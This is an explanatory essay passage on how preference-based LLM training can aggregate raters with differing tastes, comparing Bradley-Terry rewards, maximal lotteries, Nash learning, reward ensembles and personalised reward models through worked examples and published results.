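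Cycles can't occur when all raters' preferences are single-peaked along the same scale, as they are in all three populations. The maximal lottery then follows the median rater, whose favourite may be ornate. The number of comic notes among the candidates doesn't affect the lottery, though it could decide the winner under Borda. Halpern and colleagues note that adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the total share it and its copies receive, though adding near-copies can still change the lottery.

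Noise can make maximal lotteries less bland too. In the population with three camps, suppose raters always recognise their favourite but pick their second choice over their last only 75% of the time. The ornate note then beats both of the others, so the lottery selects it instead of the plain note.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to training. It has little to do with Nash welfare despite the name. The assistant competes against versions of itself, and training makes it more likely to give answers that raters would prefer to its opponent's. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, exact ties aside, the process targets a single answer only if a majority prefers that answer to each of the others.

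Developers can also change how much different margins of victory count. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) identifies which changes still let a system give a majority winner every time if one exists. A majority win must count at least as much as a tie, and a majority loss must count for less than a tie. A win and a loss of equal size must together count at least as much as two ties.

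In practice, developers also penalise the assistant for moving away from its starting model, and this does leave room for minority voices. With the penalty that Halpern and colleagues describe, the target is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(chance of beating the assistant's own answers / penalty weight).

Suppose raters prefer ornate notes to plain ones by 55 to 45 and the two start equally likely. The ornate note's chance of winning is then 0.05 higher than the plain one's. With a penalty weight of 0.1, ornate notes make up 62% of the output, compared with 88% under ordinary training. In the population with three camps, the same weight gives 51% plain notes, 33% ornate and 16% comic, compared with 79%, 20% and less than 1% under ordinary training. The difference between the two methods is partly a matter of units, because a 55 to 45 vote produces a gap of 0.20 in Bradley-Terry scores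 but only 0.05 here. Lowering the weight to 0.01 would raise the share of ornate notes in the two-note example to 99%.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the approach on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by asking it for its favourite colour. They invented populations of raters and drew 2,048 comparisons from each. In the five-person example described earlier, where most people liked blue best, ordinary training produced a model that nearly always answered red, while self-play produced one that nearly always answered blue. When preferences formed a cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while ordinary training settled on green. These results match the theory well, but the model was choosing between only three words, so we can infer little about prose from them.

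### Guarantees about the average

A developer might accept some unfairness if a rule served people well on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how badly a rule can do by that standard. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average value to the average value the rule achieves. If the distortion is 2, people could get as little as half the best possible value on average.

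In this model, each reader gives each answer a value between 0 and 1. Readers vote by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these values multiplied by a number, k, that sets how decisive readers are. When k is 5, a reader who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, while a reader who values them at 0.1 and 0 does so 62% of the time.

Suppose 20% of readers value the comic note at 1 and the plain one at 0, while the other 80% value the plain note at 0.1 and the comic one at 0. The comic note is worth 0.20 on average and the plain one 0.08, yet the vote is almost exactly even. Each comic-lover cares ten times as much as each other reader but moves the vote only about four times as far. If there were many notes like the plain one, every contest would be close to even, and no rule based on one vote per rater could reliably find the note the minority loves.

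Using an example of this kind, Gölz and colleagues prove that when there are many answers, every such rule has a distortion of at least

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is about 2.5 when k is 5. Maximal lotteries reach this limit, so no rule has a better worst case. The Borda winner, which ordinary training favours when the penalty is negligible, has a worse guarantee, but its distortion never exceeds the square of the limit, or about 6.4.

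When training penalizes moving away from the starting model, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but ordinary training can do much worse. This can happen when most comparisons involve a kind of answer that the assistant would hardly ever write. The reward model is then fitted mainly to those comparisons and may be inaccurate on the answers the assistant is likely to write. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* suggests that the loss is usually moderate unless this mismatch is extreme.

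The bounds also apply to LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, because it ranks models with a Bradley-Terry fit. A company that releases its highest-ranked version could therefore be rejecting one that is more useful on average.

Maximising the average doesn't protect a minority. With two opposed camps and the values in the first table, the ornate note has the highest possible average, 0.55. Always choosing it gives a distortion of 1, the best possible, but 45 readers in 100 get their least favourite note every time.

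### Asking how much raters care

The best note often depends on how much readers like their second choice, which a developer can't learn from their votes. Suppose the developer wants the highest average value. If second choices are worth 0.8, the plain note is best in all three populations. If they are worth 0.2, the votes are the same, but the ornate note is best in the first two populations and the plain note is only narrowly best in the third, by 0.56 to 0.55.

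Ratings could supply the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model trained by ordinary regression on readers' values learns the average, even without information about why readers disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on each rater's HelpSteer2 ratings, and it predicted preferences about as accurately (67.5%) as the Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote (67.8%). But it was no better at finding divisive pairs, because an average doesn't show how much opinions vary.

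Ratings also have problems. One rater's 5 may mean the same as another's 3, and people can exaggerate to influence the result. For example, someone who loves jokes could give every serious note a 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters already have a reason to misreport their preferences under Borda. Hired raters may have little reason to exaggerate, but users rating an assistant they rely on every day might. Ratings of individual notes would also miss how irritating it is to read the same joke for the fiftieth time.

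If developers could solve these problems, an intense minority might sometimes win, as the 20% of readers who love comic writing would in the earlier example. But the other 80% would then get jokes they don't enjoy, because training would still favour one voice for everyone.

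## Keeping several voices: mixtures, groups and personal rewards

A company can offer several voices instead of choosing one and disappointing the readers who dislike it. It could pick a voice at random for each answer, or learn which voice each user likes and write in that one. Both designs preserve distinctive prose, but they differ greatly in how much they help readers.

In the first population, 45 raters like the ornate note (A) best, 40 like the comic one (C) and 15 like the plain one (B). As before, a favourite is worth 1, a second choice 0.2 and a last choice 0.

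| What the assistant writes | Average value | Readers who get their favourite | Readers who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.32 | 15% | 0% |
| A random voice, in proportion to first choices | 0.42 | 38.5% | 42% |
| Always A | 0.48 | 45% | 40% |
| Each reader's favourite | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

The random design can't beat the best single voice on average, because its value is an average of the three voices' values. But it does keep using minority voices. People who love comic notes get one 40% of the time. If raters were a little less consistent, a maximal lottery would always choose ornate notes, and these people would never get a comic one. Most of the benefit, though, comes from matching voices to readers.

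Matching can also work when the assistant often guesses wrong. Suppose its wrong guesses are split equally between the other two voices. It then needs to guess right only about 42% of the time to do as well as always writing A. If it guesses right 70% of the time, the average value is 0.73.

### Reward models that split as the raters do

A developer who wants to offer several voices first needs several training targets. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ensemble of reward models whose weights add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score an answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If three models matched the tastes of the three groups above and had weights of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the ensemble would be perfectly calibrated.

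Finding a perfect ensemble is computationally hard even for a single request, but a small one can come close. If a developer could copy the preferences of k raters chosen at random, the share of them who prefer one answer to another would differ from the true share only by chance, with an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 raters, the average squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of no more than about ten percentage points. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove more generally that the number of models needed grows no faster than one divided by the permitted squared error.

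The researchers train the models one at a time. The first learns to predict what share of raters prefers each answer. To add the next model, they measure how far the ensemble's vote is from the real split on each pair, train the new model on those gaps, and readjust the weights. This requires several raters for every pair, but no record of who they were.

The researchers trained ensembles of eight models, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On new requests, two to four models were enough to match the splits among raters better than any single model that always names a winner. That standard is fairly easy to beat, because naming a winner on an evenly split pair contradicts half the raters, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model could give both answers the same score. But each member of the ensemble ranks answers in its own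 definite way, so a developer can train a separate assistant on each one. The members did rank the same answers differently, but the researchers did not train assistants on them.

Calibration also can't guarantee that the ensemble contains every group's favourite voice. Suppose 5 raters rank the notes A, B, C, 40 rank them A, C, B, 15 rank them B, A, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Every two-way vote comes out the same as in the first population, but now nobody likes comic notes best and 55 raters like plain ones best. An ensemble fitted to the votes could match either population, so it might write comic notes 40% of the time or never. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes can't settle how many people rank an answer first. Asking raters to pick their favourite of the three notes would show this directly.

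The paper suggests three ways to use the resulting assistants. A company can show users several answers or merge them into one, choose the assistant that fits a user's stated preference, or pick one at random according to the weights. Merging answers would bring back the compromise the ensemble was meant to avoid. Picking at random gives readers 0.42 in the first population, so the full benefit depends on choosing the right assistant for each user.

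### How many voices a company needs

The sorting method that Chakraborty and colleagues used to find the worst-off group produces a separate reward model for each group of raters. A company could train an assistant with each model and give users the assistant for their group.

Even two assistants would help a great deal. If one writes ornate notes and the other comic ones, 85 readers in the first population get their favourite and the other 15 get their second choice, for an average of 0.88. Ornate and plain assistants would give 0.68, and plain and comic ones 0.64. The best pair therefore leaves out the plain note, even though it wins under both majority vote and Bradley-Terry when there can be only one voice. This holds as long as readers like their second choice less than their favourite.

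These figures depend on the assumption that each group has a single, consistent taste. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues object that people's preferences change with the context, that people with the same recorded background can still disagree sharply, and that small groups may supply too little data. LoRe, a 2025 method by Bose and colleagues, loosens the assumption by representing each user's preferences as a weighted mix of a few shared reward models. One person's score for an answer might combine the scores from a model that rewards brevity, weighted at 70%, and a model that rewards jokes, weighted at 30%. The developer then has to learn only a few weights for each user.

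### A reward for each person

Fully personal methods give every user their own reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates why with one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A shared reward model would give both kinds of answer about the same score and satisfy neither user.

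The best-known personal method is variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. An encoder takes a few of a user's comparisons and summarises them as a short list of numbers, and a reward model scores answers using both the text and that list. During training, the system summarises some of a person's choices and uses the summary to predict others. A penalty keeps the summaries close to a standard distribution unless a difference improves the predictions. To personalise the assistant itself, developers train it on rewards for many summaries, so that a new user needs to make only a few comparisons.

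The method only needs to know which comparisons came from the same person. In the main language test, each simulated user answered two to eight questions. One type of user cared only about helpfulness and the other only about honesty, and the researchers removed pairs on which the two types agreed. A shared Bradley-Terry model based on GPT-2 predicted 50% of choices correctly, no better than guessing, while the personal method predicted 75%. With four types of user, the figures were 53% and 61%.

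Poddar and colleagues also had the system choose the questions whose answers would reveal most about the user. In simulated robot tasks, it performed as well with half as many questions. An assistant could do the same by asking a new user to choose between the lamb shanks and the boiled sock rather than between two plain notes.

A later paper, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026), shows that when comparisons are few and noisy, the reward model can learn to ignore the user summary and rely on the text alone. The method then in effect trains one shared reward, but uses more computation than training one directly. With four types of simulated user, it predicted 57% of choices, the same as Bradley-Terry.

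Their remedy invents an opposite for every user, with all the choices reversed, and trains the encoder to give the two users opposite summaries. A summary that didn't depend on the user's choices would fail this test. Accuracy rose to about 62% with four types of user, but by only about one percentage point with two. Kim and Kim also acknowledge that supplying these comparisons may burden users.

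### Predicting what real people choose

Simulated users have simple tastes and never change their minds. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also compares personal methods on real people's choices. Its own method first learns from a user's few comparisons, then guesses which other answers that user would like or dislike, and trains on the guesses it is most confident about. The comparison includes MRM, from *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains a starting reward model that developers can adapt to a new user with a few examples. The table shows how often each method predicted the choices of users who were not in the main training data.

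| Method | Simulated users | Real judgments of Reddit summaries | Real Chatbot Arena users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared Bradley-Terry model | 89.0% | 64.3% | 78.1% |
| LoRe | 94.0% | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| MRM | 92.0% | 69.8% | 77.2% |
| PerSPL | 95.5% | 70.1% | 81.0% |

The gains on Reddit summaries are substantial. In Chatbot Arena, only PerSPL clearly improved on the shared model. Its three-point gain was about as large as the variation in the shared model's accuracy between training runs. Variational preference learning did worse than the shared model on both sets of real users, but the researchers ran it on the much older GPT-2, so this is not a fair test of the idea.

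A method may become more accurate by learning the shared taste better, without learning anyone's personal taste. To distinguish the two, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, gave each user a score with a shared part and a personal part, then deleted the personal part. They used 200 people from Community Alignment, a large dataset described below, with a median of 225 pairs each. Deleting the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Including it didn't improve accuracy even for people with at least 250 pairs.

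Personalisation did not help new users either. When the researchers fitted a personal part to five of a new user's comparisons, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared part alone, and using up to 50 comparisons never gave an improvement. But the shared part beat the original reward model by about three points, even for people who were not in its training data. If the researchers had compared only the original model and the complete personal model, that whole gain would have seemed to come from personalisation.

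The method can find strong personal tastes. For simulated users with opposed tastes, a shared score predicted 52% of choices and personal scores predicted 91%. When the researchers planted two opposed tastes in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values with 1,500 people from 75 countries, personal scores raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. But Eldagla and colleagues caution that real tastes may be weaker or take another form. They also represented every answer with measurements from one existing reward model. If training had made that model insensitive to differences in voice, the personal scores couldn't use them either.

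They also found that an error in the software released with LoRe caused it to store winning answers as ordinary text and losing ones as lists in brackets. A model could pick the winner from the punctuation. After they corrected the error, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

These results weaken the case that large, stable differences between people explain most split judgments. They are weaker evidence about prose style, because PRISM focuses on values and few of its comparisons would have been between an ornate answer and a comic one.

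A more ordinary reason for failure is lack of data. According to *EXACT* (2026), PRISM has about 19.5 comparisons per person, and separate reward models for ten of its users predicted only 50–59% of their choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' study of divided raters found disagreements over aesthetic taste in about 5% of pairs. At that rate, a typical PRISM user would have judged about one pair that revealed their taste in prose.

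Comparing answers that differ in voice could reveal much more about a reader's preference. If a reader picks their preferred voice four times in five, the majority of five such votes identifies it 94% of the time. A developer could collect those five votes directly by showing the reader five pairs of answers that differ in voice. At the 5% rate, collecting them from ordinary comparisons would take about 100 comparisons.

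A user's past writing may reduce the need for preference comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranked possible answers using only a profile of each user's content, with no preference votes, and did about as well as variational preference learning. But its score measured how closely the chosen text matched a reference text, not whether the user liked it.

### When the candidates are too alike

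No method can learn that someone loves comic notes if every note they see is plain. Suppose a model writes comic notes 5% of the time. If it writes two notes independently, the chance that exactly one is comic is less than 10%. A person who judged 20 such pairs would have about two chances to show a preference for comic notes.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found this problem with people's values. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers to everyday requests. The answers expressed values ranging from traditional and religious to secular and rational, and from economic and physical security to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country, but 21 language models, answering in English, nearly always favoured secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

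Taking several answers from one model didn't help much. On average, only 15% of sets of four independent answers included a traditional one, and 30% included one that stressed security. The researchers then used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking a model for four answers at once that represented diverse values, without naming any values. The rates rose to 60% and 53%.

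To test whether training could use this extra variety, the researchers took requests from PRISM and had an AI judge always choose the answer closer to a given value. The target preference was therefore clear and constant, and only the candidate answers differed. The researchers then trained models on these choices, and the same judge compared them with the original models. Training on independent answers barely shifted the models towards the given value, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models trained on negatively correlated answers from a single model won about 70–90% of comparisons.

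The researchers used this kind of sampling to build Community Alignment, which first appeared in July 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. The median person made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests. Researchers can therefore study both how people disagree about the same answers and how one person chooses across many comparisons.

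This evidence concerns values, but the same problem would affect voice. A developer could ask for an ornate, a plain and a comic version of each note. That may not help, though, because varied candidates can reveal a minority taste only if one exists, and Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personalization on Community Alignment despite its more varied answers.

### Variety that serves nobody in particular

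Some recent methods restore varied output without collecting individual users' preferences. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to play several numbered roles. Six roles answer the same request, and each answer earns a bonus for differing in meaning from the one most similar to it. To prevent the model from earning the bonus with nonsense, an answer qualifies only if a reward model scores it above a minimum based on the original model's answers to that request.

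When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, up from about 18 before training. Its average score on general tests of ability also rose by 10.3 points. Unlike asking for a list, this training changes the model itself. Users who leave out the role number still get the model's standard kind of answer.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) instead preserve the variety a model learns in pretraining. They begin each pretraining document with a short description, such as its topic and the people involved. During supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to write good answers that fit the descriptions, but not to change which descriptions it chooses. When the model answers a request, it first writes a description and then a matching answer. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed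 about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base model and an ordinary fine-tuned one.

Neither method is designed to serve minority tastes. An assistant could write notes cancelling dinner with Sam that blame a cold, a late train or a burst pipe, and score well for variety even if every note was in the same plain style. Conversely, an assistant that always wrote comic notes for someone who loves them would serve a minority taste without varying its voice. Numbered roles might produce different voices, but users would still have to find the role they liked.

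Personal rewards need some of this variety too. Without it, each user's assistant may keep repeating one joke, as the assistant trained on a single rater's choices did.

### Changing tastes and surprising answers

A user's favourite voice can depend on the occasion. Someone who loves comic notes may want a plain one when cancelling on a grieving friend. A fixed personal reward would get this wrong unless the user's earlier comparisons included similar situations. Reward ensembles don't tie a voice to a user, but the developer still has to decide which voice suits the request.

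Personalisation may also narrow what people see. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prefer small ensembles partly because they worry that extreme personalisation could reinforce biases and create echo chambers. The main risk with style is smaller, since a reader who always gets comic notes may just never discover that they enjoy ornate ones. An assistant could write in each of the other voices one time in ten. This would lower the average value in the first population from 1.0 to 0.82, still far above that of any single voice.

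Random variety has the opposite problem, because users can't predict what they will get. A person who sends ten work emails may not want one of them to mention lamb shanks. Randomly assigning each user one voice would make the assistant consistent, but 42% of readers in the first population would then always get the note they like least. A plain default with an optional varied mode, as in *Forty Shades of Blue*, avoids both problems for users who know about the option.

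The simplest alternative is to let people ask for the style they want. This takes little effort, needs no past votes and lets a user ask for jokes one day and plain prose the next. For anyone who can describe their taste, it may work better than a personal reward based on a few noisy comparisons. *EXACT* partly automates this by finding relevant preferences in a user's history and adding them to each request.

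But users don't always get the range or voice they ask for. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several different stories increased variety, but fine-tuned models' output was still less varied than base models'. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues cite evidence that models told to adopt a particular perspective often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

Many people will also never ask for a particular voice. If half the readers in the first population requested their favourite voice and got it, while the rest got the plain default, the average value would be 0.66. Those who didn't ask would still get 0.32, including readers who would love a comic note but would never think to request one.
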